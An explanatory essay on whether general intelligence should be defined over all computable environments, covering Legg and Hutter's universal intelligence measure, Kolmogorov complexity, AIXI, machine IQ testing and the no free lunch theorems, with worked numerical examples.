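# Should general intelligence be defined across all environments? Universal measures and the limits of testing

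## What it means to define intelligence across all environments

Universal definitions of intelligence, proposed mostly by computer scientists, equate intelligence with success at reaching goals, measured across every situation that a computer could in principle simulate, from guessing games to worlds quite unlike ours. They are meant to define intelligence without using humans as the standard. The best known is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Other researchers hold that intelligence only makes sense relative to some range of situations, such as those that people or animals face. The disagreement matters in practice because people now routinely rank machines against each other and against humans, and every such ranking depends on the choice of tasks.

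### Agents, environments and rewards

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical feedback. Legg and Hutter explain it with a coin game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle a player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise, and the game repeats. The player is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a rat or a program. The system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The agent observes how the coins land, and the payout is its reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing.

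Rewards replace instructions because a tester cannot explain a goal to a dog or assume that an unfamiliar machine understands language. Food works as a reward for the dog, and a number can work for the machine. The drawback, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, is that the test does not separate finding out what the task is from solving it.

With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and the other two results a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time and one head only 18%, so an agent that always guesses two does very well. Which of these fixed guesses is better overall depends on the task distribution, meaning the set of tasks or environments together with the weight each one carries in the total. If the two games count equally, "always two" wins, with an average of 53 cents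 a round against 34. If the fair game carries nine tenths of the weight, the same two agents average 31 and 47 cents, so "always one" wins. A third agent that counts the heads and adjusts its guess will, over a long run, come close to the best possible result in both games.

Legg and Hutter want to capture roughly that flexibility. They distilled a collection of psychologists' definitions of intelligence into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and took "wide range" to mean every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, including those with chance events. Their formula adds up an agent's expected reward over all of these environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. They excluded environments that aren't computable because some have no finite description, so nobody could run an agent in them, and most have too little structure for an agent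 to learn anything.

Legg and Hutter explicitly offer this as a definition of intelligence, not a test, which would estimate intelligence from finite evidence. They compare this with how randomness is defined. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of digits random when it has no regularity that would allow it to be compressed. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a battery of statistical tests. If the battery were the definition, a patterned sequence constructed to pass every test would count as random.

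In an opposing tradition, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Instruments have come before definitions in other fields. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) note in *On the universality of cognitive tests* that people built thermometers before they knew exactly what they were measuring. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks measurement has to wait for theory, but it helps less when the thing being tested may have been built to pass the test.

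### Three meanings of "universal"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "universal". Legg and Hutter's definition is universal because it covers all environments, and an agent earns a high score by succeeding across all of them, or at least across the ones that carry most weight. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo use "universal" for a test that any kind of subject can take, whether human, animal, machine or hybrid. The task stays exactly the same for every subject, but the tester adapts the interface through which the subject receives the task and gives answers.

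People also call a system universal, or "general", when it could learn anything computable given unlimited time and memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, meant this when he called human brains "extremely general" in an exchange covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use "general intelligence" for this capacity to adapt and reserve "universal intelligence" for acting well over all computable environments.

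Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others. A single maze, with food pellets for rats and a screen for people, could suit many kinds of taker but still cover only one kind of environment. A program that tries every candidate solution in turn may eventually solve a huge range of problems. Legg and Hutter remark that such success in the very long run might not require much intelligence, and the program would earn little wherever rewards go to early answers. So even if brains can in principle learn anything, it does not follow that they would score well over all environments.

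### Why IQ tests do not simply transfer to machines

Good tests of human intelligence already exist. Alfred Binet produced the first modern one in 1905, with thirty short tasks and a score that compared each child with others of the same age. Modern IQ tests also score people relative to others. Testers set the human average at 100, usually with a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ is a position within a human population. An hour of puzzles can indicate how well someone will do on many other tasks because human abilities are correlated. People who do well at number series also tend to do well at vocabulary and spatial problems. The psychologist Charles Spearman called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence.

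A program's abilities need not go together in this way. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines. It looked for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to recognise the type of question, then ran a ready-made routine for that type. For a series of numbers, it checked a few familiar patterns, such as constant steps, constant ratios and Fibonacci sums. For questions that ask which letters finish one word and begin another, it searched a word list. It averaged 96.27 over twelve tests. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but had trouble with tests that relied on general knowledge and language. Its lowest score was 59.

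The program had help in passing the tests. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a form it could read, so that "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt" (one answer is "se", for "wise" and "sent"). For picture questions and other types it could not handle, they gave it the average score for a random guess. Even so, a small change of wording could make it fail, and it could do nothing outside its few question types. The help raised its score, but that is hardly a defence of the tests, because it makes even clearer how little ability lay behind a result near the human average. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) add in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the program was a third-year undergraduate project, took a quarter of a semester's work, and used a list of 25,143 words.

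Legg and Hutter attribute this failure to IQ testers' assumption that the taker is not a collection of special-purpose tricks for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe with a human, or even an ape. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, distinguish whether passing such a test is sufficient for intelligence from whether it is necessary. The 2003 program shows that passing is not sufficient. Passing is not necessary either if an intelligent taker can fail because it does not know the language or cannot handle the format, as an extraterrestrial might on an English-language test.

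One could try to repair the tests by making them broader and keeping them secret. The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011 that experts put together a new battery for computers. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo object that the experts would come to choose tasks that current machines cannot yet do, much as websites use distorted letters to keep out bots, and would have to replace the battery as machines improved. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues surveyed about thirty programs built since the 1960s and found that very few tackled more than one kind of test. They also warned of the "big switch", a small program that sends each question to a separate specialised routine. A varied battery makes this approach more laborious but doesn't rule it out.

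Large language models can't be dismissed as collections of tricks for IQ questions, because they also write software and hold conversations. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reported an estimated IQ near 136 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and scores of 145 for two models on a separate ranking based on a Mensa test. But a score of 136 doesn't necessarily mean the same for a model as for a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare testing models this way to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse.

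Their argument has a precise form. Psychologists commonly model the score on question *i* as

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the hidden trait, λ_i is how strongly the question reflects that trait, α_i is a constant and ε_i is noise. Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance: takers with the same level of ξ must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. If invariance fails between people and models, then either the test is flawed or the trait is something different in the two groups. The worked example that Sühr and colleagues give concerns personality tests, so for IQ their case is a demand for evidence that is missing, and falls short of a demonstration that the scores are meaningless.

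The evidence would have to come from a population of machines, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued in 2012 that there is no such thing as an average machine, since a machine can behave in any way that someone can program. Statisticians can now study thousands of language models, but these are all one kind of machine, and that kind is changing fast.

### Simplicity and the reference machine

IQ tests reward a preference for simple explanations, and a definition of intelligence across all environments keeps this feature. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. Legg and Hutter, who use this example, regard this preference as part of intelligence, and they need a measure of simplicity that does not depend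 on human taste.

They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the object, written as a string of 0s and 1s, p is a program, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer (in effect the programming language) on which the program runs. A string of a trillion zeros has a tiny complexity because a program of a few dozen characters can print it by repeating "write 0" a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no such shortcut, so its shortest program must more or less contain the whole string. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. The complexity of an environment is likewise the length of the shortest program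 that describes how it responds to an agent.

A string's complexity depends on the reference machine, but only to a limited extent. Any universal computer can imitate any other when given a translation program, so changing the machine alters the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of that program. This result is usually called the invariance theorem (Halmes, 2013, *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*). The fixed number can still be very large. For example, a language could have a one-letter command that prints one particular random string of a trillion bits. The string would be as simple as possible in that language, but the program translating it into an ordinary language would have to contain the whole string.

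Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require running all the shorter ones, but some never stop, and no general method can identify those in advance. Faster computers do not get around this limit, known as the halting problem. Researchers who need numbers use computable substitutes, which typically account for a program's running time as well as its length.

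### A weighting or a selection

A definition of intelligence across all environments has to weight them unequally, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Weighting them by simplicity avoids this, but then nobody can compute an agent's exact score, and the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter concede that a different machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the reference machine is simple, but they have not proved this.

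Anyone who builds a test has to select a finite set of tasks instead of summing over infinitely many environments, and the selection can be quite accidental. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, has 303 questions in chemistry and 1,763 in law. A plain average therefore counts law almost six times as heavily as chemistry, which favors a model that is strong in law over one that is strong in chemistry. There is no obvious reason why legal knowledge should be the better sign of general intelligence.

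Goldfeder and colleagues raise a similar dilemma for definitions. They argue that if a definition covers everything computable, no system with finite resources can do well by it, and if it covers a chosen subset of tasks, it is not general. The first half of this argument demands more than a measure needs, since a scale can rank agents properly even when none of them gets near the top. But a measure does need weights that people who favour different environments could accept. The choice of weights does not always matter. In the coin game, for example, the agent that counted heads would outscore both stubborn guessers in the long run under either weighting. The choice matters when each of two capable agents does better than the other in some environment, and then we cannot tell from their scores in the separate environments which weighting to use.

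## The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter define an agent's universal intelligence as the weighted sum of its expected rewards in all computable environments. Each extra bit in the shortest description of an environment halves that environment's weight. They sketched the idea in a 2005 poster, set out the formula in a short report, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), and argued for it at length a year later. The parts of the formula correspond to the parts of their informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

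### The interaction

The agent and the environment take turns. In each cycle the environment sends an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action *a* from a finite list. This produces a history:

o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

The agent, written π, is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, given the whole history so far. The environment, written μ, is the same kind of rule for the next observation and reward. For example, in the game with two fair coins, μ gives a probability of 1/2 to a reward of 1 after the guess "one head", and 1/4 after either of the other guesses. Because both rules use the whole history, an agent can learn from much earlier events and an environment can react to them. The setup doesn't specify how the agent chooses its actions, and Legg and Hutter note that π could even be a human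 pushing buttons on a keyboard.

### How rewards add up over time

Which of two agents does better can depend on how many cycles we count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

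The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is discounting, which multiplies a reward *i* cycles ahead by γ^i for some number γ below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward 100 cycles away keeps about 0.6% of its value, so the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. This is a problem for a universal definition, because some task will always need a longer horizon. Each value of γ would also give a different definition of intelligence.

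Legg and Hutter put the restriction on the environments instead. They admit only environments whose total reward, over the whole interaction, can never exceed 1. The value of an agent in an environment is then simply its expected total:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

One environment may provide nearly all its reward within ten cycles and another may provide most of it only after a million, so the timing of reward is part of each environment.

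An obvious objection is that the real world doesn't limit rewards this way. Legg and Hutter answer that the universe contains no rewards. The pain of touching something hot, for example, is an interpretation built into humans. Strictly, they say, the model should have a third component, a goal system that assigns rewards based on the state of the environment, and the limit of 1 would apply to that system. The agent can't be allowed to control it, because the best strategy would then be to give itself the maximum reward. For simplicity, they treat the goal system as part of the environment. This seems a fair reply, but the question of how much patience should count remains. The answer now depends on the weights given to environments that give rewards quickly and slowly, instead of on γ.

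### The weights

The sum covers every computable environment that respects the limit on reward. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of its outcomes, even if no program can predict the outcomes themselves. This includes games of chance, since a program can calculate that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads. Legg and Hutter know of no physical process that would fall outside the set, and they expect an agent that can handle all computable environments to still do well in a universe that is only approximately computable.

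They choose the weights by considering the agent's position. After any finite history, many environments are still consistent with what the agent has seen, and it has to guess which one it is in. By Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, it should favor the simpler environments. Agents that follow this principle should therefore score higher, at least on average.

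An example from Legg and Hutter shows why "on average" matters. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for answering yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but a yes to that note gets the player shot. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want the sensible player to be rated as more intelligent. The weights tend to have this effect, because the game with the trap normally takes a longer program to describe than the same game without it, and so gets less weight.

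Each bit has two possible values, so they let each additional bit halve the weight. An environment of complexity K(μ) gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), and the universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the admitted environments. The reference machine accepts only programs of which none is the beginning of another, and this guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1. The score therefore always lies between 0 and 1. (The weights are also why Legg and Hutter think the no free lunch theorem, which assumes equal weights, does not apply.)

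In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be true. They point out that scientists find simplicity and complexity together, with particles making up galaxies and cells making up mammals.

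Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, whatever the world is like. If infinitely many weights have a finite total, only finitely many of them can exceed any given size, say one in a million. One of the environments with those weights must be the most complex, and every environment more complex than that must weigh one in a million or less. So any weighting of all computable environments must give little weight to those beyond some level of complexity. But this argument doesn't determine how fast the weights should fall, and it would allow a weighting that favoured environments of 500 bits over those of 5. Legg and Hutter do rely on Occam's razor for their specific rule, which halves the weight with every bit, and the objection has force against that rule.

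### A worked example

Take just three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 6 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64.

| Agent | Value in A (2 bits) | Value in B (3 bits) | Value in C (6 bits) | Contribution to Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.234 |
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

As Legg and Hutter intended, the generalist scores fifteen times as high as the C specialist, although it is mediocre everywhere and the specialist is perfect at the most complex task. But in the last row, an agent that has mastered only the simplest environment, and earns nothing in the other two, scores higher than the generalist. The formula penalises narrow agents heavily when their speciality is complex and much less when it is simple, so it doesn't reward breadth as such.

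Alexander (2019) turns this into a general objection in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but performance in environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determines the score. A hundred bits is roughly what a computer needs to store a twelve-letter word, and too little to hold the rules of chess in most programming languages. Halmes also criticises the very high weight on the simplest problems.

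The first half of Alexander's claim is true, since there are infinitely many environments and only finitely many programs of up to 100 bits. The second half is less certain. An extra bit of complexity halves the weight of a single environment, but it also nearly doubles the number of environments at that length. A standard counting result puts the number of environments with complexity *n* at roughly 2^(n − K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number *n* itself. Their combined weight is therefore about 2^(−K(n)), which for typical *n* shrinks only a little faster than 1/n. So complex environments may together make up a noticeable share of the total weight, and the share beyond 100 bits depends on the reference machine.

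A narrower objection remains, and I think it is serious and hard to avoid. No single complex task can noticeably affect the score. If the shortest description of an occupation is a thousand bits long, doing it perfectly instead of failing completely adds about 10⁻³⁰¹.

Legg and Hutter accept this deliberately. A high score implies the agent does well in most simple and moderately complex environments. They think such an agent would be impressively powerful whether or not we call it intelligent.

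Alexander's alternative drops the weights. He treats environments as voters, each voting for the agent that earns more reward in it, however small the margin. This requires a rule for counting infinitely many votes. Mathematicians have proved that suitable rules exist, but also that nobody can give an explicit example of one. Alexander concedes that Legg and Hutter's measure is more tractable.

### Complexity is not difficulty

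The measure gives more weight to simple environments, but these are not necessarily easy, and complex environments are not necessarily hard. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with a rich web of relationships between actions and observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It is complex because a full description would be long, but even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. A simple environment can also be very hard. For example, a few lines of code can multiply two enormous prime numbers and reward an agent for recovering them from the product.

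Legg and Hutter consider a problem difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex. They still weight each environment by its complexity rather than its difficulty, because the weights are meant to reward the use of Occam's razor. The razor applies to hypotheses, and a hypothesis is a model of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward.

This is consistent, but an environment that gives every agent the maximum reward adds the same amount to every score. It takes up part of the scale without affecting the ranking, and a tester who drew it would learn nothing from it. Halmes therefore lists the lack of a real measure of difficulty among the obstacles to turning the definition into a test.

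### From random play to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the formula by considering how it would rank different agents. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, apart from agents that try to do badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, also scores very low. It does extremely well at chess, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others.

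A very basic learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. A learner whose table also covers the previous cycle ranks higher. It can cope with an environment that gives a reward only when the agent switches between "up" and "down", which the basic learner cannot. A learner that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. It will climb a playground slide, which brings no reward, so that it can slide down, which does. A short-sighted agent stays at the bottom and collects a small reward for resting, although climbing and sliding brings more than five times as much over two cycles.

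The order is plausible, but the arguments for it are sketches, not proofs. In the up-and-down environment, each possible reward is half the previous one, so the first five make up 97% of the total. By the time a learner has filled in enough of its table to see the pattern, little reward is left. A longer memory also requires a larger table, which takes longer to fill, so the more sophisticated learner could do worse where rewards come early. Legg and Hutter say only that it does better "in general", and they acknowledge that more complex agents are usually difficult to rank theoretically.

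AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years before, has the highest score. Legg and Hutter show that the weighted sum over all environments equals an agent's value in a single mixture of them. It is as if a lottery picked the environment, with the weights as the odds, and the agent had to act without knowing which one it was in. AIXI does best in this mixture because, at every step, it considers all the computable environments that could have produced its history, updates their odds, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

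In the three-environment example, the odds for A, B and C start at 16 : 8 : 1. If the first observation is impossible in A and equally likely in B and C, the odds for B and C become 8 : 1, and AIXI gives B a probability of 89%. It would then weigh the rewards each action earns in B and in C. It also explores without special instruction, because learning which environment it is in can raise its later rewards.

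*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that no agent can score higher than AIXI if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. AIXI is not computable, so it sets an upper bound but cannot be built. The bound applies only to the weighted total. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, stresses that other agents can do better in individual environments. A large neural network may well beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. The report adds that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained language model would first give AIXI the same training data.

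In 2007 Legg and Hutter supported their measure partly by citing AIXI's other strengths, above all that it converges to optimal behaviour wherever a general agent can. Later work has weakened this support. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this is false in general, and that with a badly chosen prior AIXI never does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, attribute the failure to too little exploration. AIXI still has the maximum score, but because it is defined to maximise that score, this is little evidence that the score measures the right thing.

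Although Legg and Hutter's definition started from psychologists' descriptions of human intelligence, their ranking doesn't include humans. They expect people to exploit the patterns in extremely simple environments, but they don't know how people would do in more complex ones. Because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, they raise the possibility that people wouldn't score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms.

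### The giant look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass for human in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would seem intelligent but, he argued, would have no intelligence. The same objection applies to any measure based only on behaviour, as Legg and Hutter accept.

The objection can be made exact for Leike and Hutter, who use discounting. They cite a result that if two agents act identically for the first *k* steps, their values can differ by at most the share of the discounting weight that falls after step *k*. Suppose a table lists AIXI's action for every possible history up to step *k*. The table is finite because the sets of actions and observations are finite, and a large enough *k* brings its score as close to AIXI's as desired. This is one way to see why, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016)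 states, computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Even with only four possible combinations of observation and reward, a table for 100 steps would need over 10⁶⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the Earth. There is also no general procedure for filling in the table, because AIXI is uncomputable.

Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table, because an agent with a very high score can by definition succeed in a huge range of environments. They don't count efficiency as part of intelligence. In their view, a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would be no more intelligent than the human, despite having a smaller brain. Others would build limits on time and memory into the definition. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) observes that two agents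 with identical behaviour get identical scores even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act.

The reply is at least consistent with what Legg and Hutter say about IQ tests. They criticized the program that passed such tests for being useless outside a few question types, and a table covering all environments would not have that fault. The reply will not persuade someone who thinks intelligence lies in how an agent finds its answers, and no result about scores could settle that disagreement.

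The table is a practical problem for tests, though. Alexander proves that in any single environment without chance events, an agent that ignores everything it observes can match any other agent by playing back a list of the other agent's actions. If a test consists of a few such environments and the designer of the agent being tested knows them in advance, a short list for each is enough. The table becomes absurdly large only because the definition covers such an enormous range of environments.

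### A definition that nobody can measure

Legg and Hutter defend defining intelligence without a test for it by comparing it to randomness, which no finite set of tests can define. The digits of π, for example, pass the usual statistical tests for randomness but are not random, because a short program generates them. Legg and Hutter argue that the sensible response is to look for better tests without changing the concept.

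This is a good argument against defining intelligence as whatever some battery measures. It does not show that the definition helps anyone measure intelligence, and here the comparison with randomness is less favourable. A tester can set the false-alarm rate of a statistical test of randomness so that a truly random sequence fails only one time in a hundred, which gives a failure a definite meaning. It is less clear what a tester could conclude about an agent's universal intelligence from a finite set of environments.

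Suppose the tester in the worked example has run only environments A, B and C. Their weights add up to 0.39, and all the weights together come to at most 1, so the untested environments carry at most 0.61. The generalist's true score is therefore between 0.23 and 0.84, and the score of the specialist in C is between 0.02 and 0.63. These ranges overlap, so the tester can't say which agent is more intelligent. Testing more environments narrows the ranges, but never to a single value. The weights of all environments add up to less than 1, and no program can compute the exact shortfall, so the tester never knows how much of the remaining gap belongs to untested environments. In practice, an environment's rewards may also take longer to arrive than anyone can wait.

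A test can have a known error if it measures a computable substitute for Υ. Schaul and colleagues replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts running time, draw environments at random according to the new weights, and average the results. With values between 0 and 1, a random sample of 10,000 environments would give a standard error of at most 0.005. This is only the error in estimating the substitute, and the calculation does not show how far the substitute is from Υ.

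The definition also allows mathematicians to prove things about idealised agents, and gives test designers a way to generate tasks without picking the ones that people find interesting. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition that is not suitable for evaluating real agents directly. Genewein and colleagues say their use of the score is "not literal". They take from it the idea that intelligence is a continuum with AIXI at the end, and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for building an engine. They describe human-level AI in terms of the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks, and give no value of Υ for it.

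## Whether averaging over all problems makes general intelligence impossible

A measure of intelligence over all environments is useful only if some agents can score higher on it than others. Some critics argue that none can, citing the no free lunch theorem, a 1997 result that all search methods perform equally well when their performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. If the same holds for intelligence, an agent must lose in some environments whatever it gains in others, and no agent is more intelligent in general than one that acts at random.

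### What Wolpert and Macready proved

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider programs that search a finite set of points for the one with the best value, such as the cheapest of many delivery routes. A problem is a function f that gives each point one of a finite number of values. The algorithm evaluates one point at a time and can use everything it has seen to choose the next. After m evaluations it has a list d of values. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

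Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible function f. Over the whole set of problems, then, each list of values turns up equally often whichever algorithm is running, and any score calculated from the list has the same average. Someone looking for the highest point in a landscape does no better on average by going uphill than by going downhill.

Among all the functions that match the values an algorithm has found so far, every possible value occurs equally often at any point it hasn't tried. The values it has found therefore give no information about the rest.

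The theorem counts only evaluations of new points. It leaves out the time a program spends going back to points it has already tried, as many real programs do, and the time it takes to decide where to look next. So one method can be much faster than another in practice, even over all problems equally weighted. Equal averages also allow one algorithm to beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by a narrow margin on many, as Wolpert and Macready point out.

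### From equal averages to "no such thing"

Edmonds and Gershenson (2012), in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, use the theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. Intelligence requires learning, they say, and no learning algorithm is better than any other unless it uses prior knowledge about the situations it will face. A designer can add any number of special cases or layers of reasoning, but the result will still have "blind spots" where another algorithm, possibly a simpler one, does better. They conclude that intelligence is always relative to an entity's goals and environment. For example, rats can be better than people at navigating mazes.

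The argument is that nothing can have general intelligence, because general intelligence would mean doing better on average over all problems, and no method beats any other on average over all problems. This is valid if "on average" means the same thing in both premises. In the theorem, it means an average that gives every problem equal weight. A defender of general intelligence can accept the theorem but deny that equal weights have anything to do with intelligence.

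A separate argument is that every agent has blind spots. The blog post *General intelligence test* also calls truly general intelligence impossible, on the intuition that a smarter being could always design an environment to penalise a particular algorithm. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) describes such an environment for AIXI. It contains a table of everything AIXI might do in its first n steps, and at each of those steps it gives AIXI nothing and some other agent the full reward. But this only shows that no agent is best in every environment. An agent that fails completely in one environment can still have a much higher average than its rivals if that environment has little enough weight.

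### Eight labelings

A very small case shows how much depends on the weights. Three inputs each carry a label, yes (Y) or no (N). A learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. There are eight possible labelings:

YYY, YYN, YNY, YNN, NYY, NYN, NNY, NNN

Suppose all eight labelings are equally likely. If a learner has seen Y and Y, the labeling is either YYY or YYN, so either guess about the third label is right in one of the two cases. The same holds for any other pair of labels, so every learner scores one half on average.

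If the two constant labelings, YYY and NNN, now have a weight of 0.3 each and the other six have 1/15 each, a learner that repeats the last label it saw scores about 0.73. It is right on YYY, NNN, NYY and YNN, whose weights add up to 0.3 + 0.3 + 1/15 + 1/15. A learner that always guesses the opposite of the last label is right on the other four and scores about 0.27.

One could just as well favour another pair of labelings. The table shows the results of favouring each pair in turn, with 0.3 for each labeling in the pair and 1/15 for each of the others.

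| Guess for the third label | All equal | YYY, NNN favoured | YNY, NYN favoured | YYN, NNY favoured | YNN, NYY favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last label | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Opposite of the last label | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Same as the first label | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A learner that repeats the first label does well when labels stay the same and when they alternate, which are probably the two patterns people would find most natural. It does badly when two equal labels are followed by a different one. Over the four favoured pairs, every learner again averages one half. Wolpert and Macready make the corresponding point about search algorithms, which also tie when one averages over all possible weightings instead of all possible functions. They conclude that one has to know which structure the problems have, not just that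 they have some, and choose an algorithm that fits it.

### Equal weights for agents that interact

The theorem is about search, but a universal measure also includes other kinds of environments. In these, an agent can repeat an action that gave a reward, which the theorem doesn't allow search algorithms to do. This alone can make some agents score higher than others on average. Suppose there are two levers, each of which always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, and the four combinations have equal weight. An agent pulls twice. If it stays with a lever that gave 1 and switches after a 0, its average total reward is 1.25. If it switches after a 1 and stays after a 0, its average is 0.75.

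Hibbard found that all agents again get exactly the same score, the average of the possible rewards, if the environments are machines with a finite number of internal states, all machines with the same number of states have equal weight, and no machine ever enters the same state twice. The proof groups machines that are identical except for the reward that one action brings in one state. A machine enters that state at most once, and the agent behaves identically in all the grouped machines until then, so every possible reward comes up equally often.

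Hibbard argues that the seemingly artificial ban on repeated states holds in the physical universe, because by the second law of thermodynamics some irreversible process is always going on somewhere. People still learn, because the present resembles the past without exactly repeating it. If all environments had equal weight, these resemblances would not help with prediction. Hibbard therefore concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. The result counts against measuring intelligence with equal weights, but leaves open whether some agents are better than others under different weights.

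Legg and Hutter reply to Edmonds that their measure weights environments unequally. They allow that a more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, though not of AIXI, but say they know of none. No such limit exists below AIXI's score, because enormous look-up tables are computable agents and can come arbitrarily close to that score.

Their conclusion is right, but unequal weights alone are not enough to establish it. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the exact condition, which Igel and Toussaint proved in 2004. All search methods tie if and only if functions that contain the same values in a different order always have the same weight. The weighting that favours YYY and NNN is unequal but meets this condition, because the three labelings with one yes have equal weights, and so do the three with two.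 This weighting helps with predicting a label, but if the task were to find a yes by uncovering as few labels as possible, the order of uncovering them would make no difference.

Search methods also stop being equal on average when problems are weighted by simplicity. In a large space, a function whose only peak is at the first point has a short description. If the peak is elsewhere, the description usually has to be longer to specify its position. Two functions can therefore contain the same values in a different order and have different weights. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that, under a universal prior, some search methods do better than others once the space is large enough.

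### How large the advantage is

Everitt and colleagues also proved that the advantage is limited, because the expected time to find the best point always grows in proportion to the size of the space. Their argument can be illustrated with a million closed boxes, one of which holds a prize. An empty box gives no hint of where the prize is, so if all positions are equally likely, any method has to open about 500,000 boxes on average. Yet such puzzles are simple to describe. About 20 bits are enough to specify where the prize is, whereas a typical random way of filling all the boxes takes about a million. A preference for simplicity therefore gives these puzzles a share of the total weight that doesn't vanish as the number of boxes grows. If they had a thousandth of the weight, even an uncomputable search method would need at least 500 openings on average, and ten times as many with ten times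 as many boxes.

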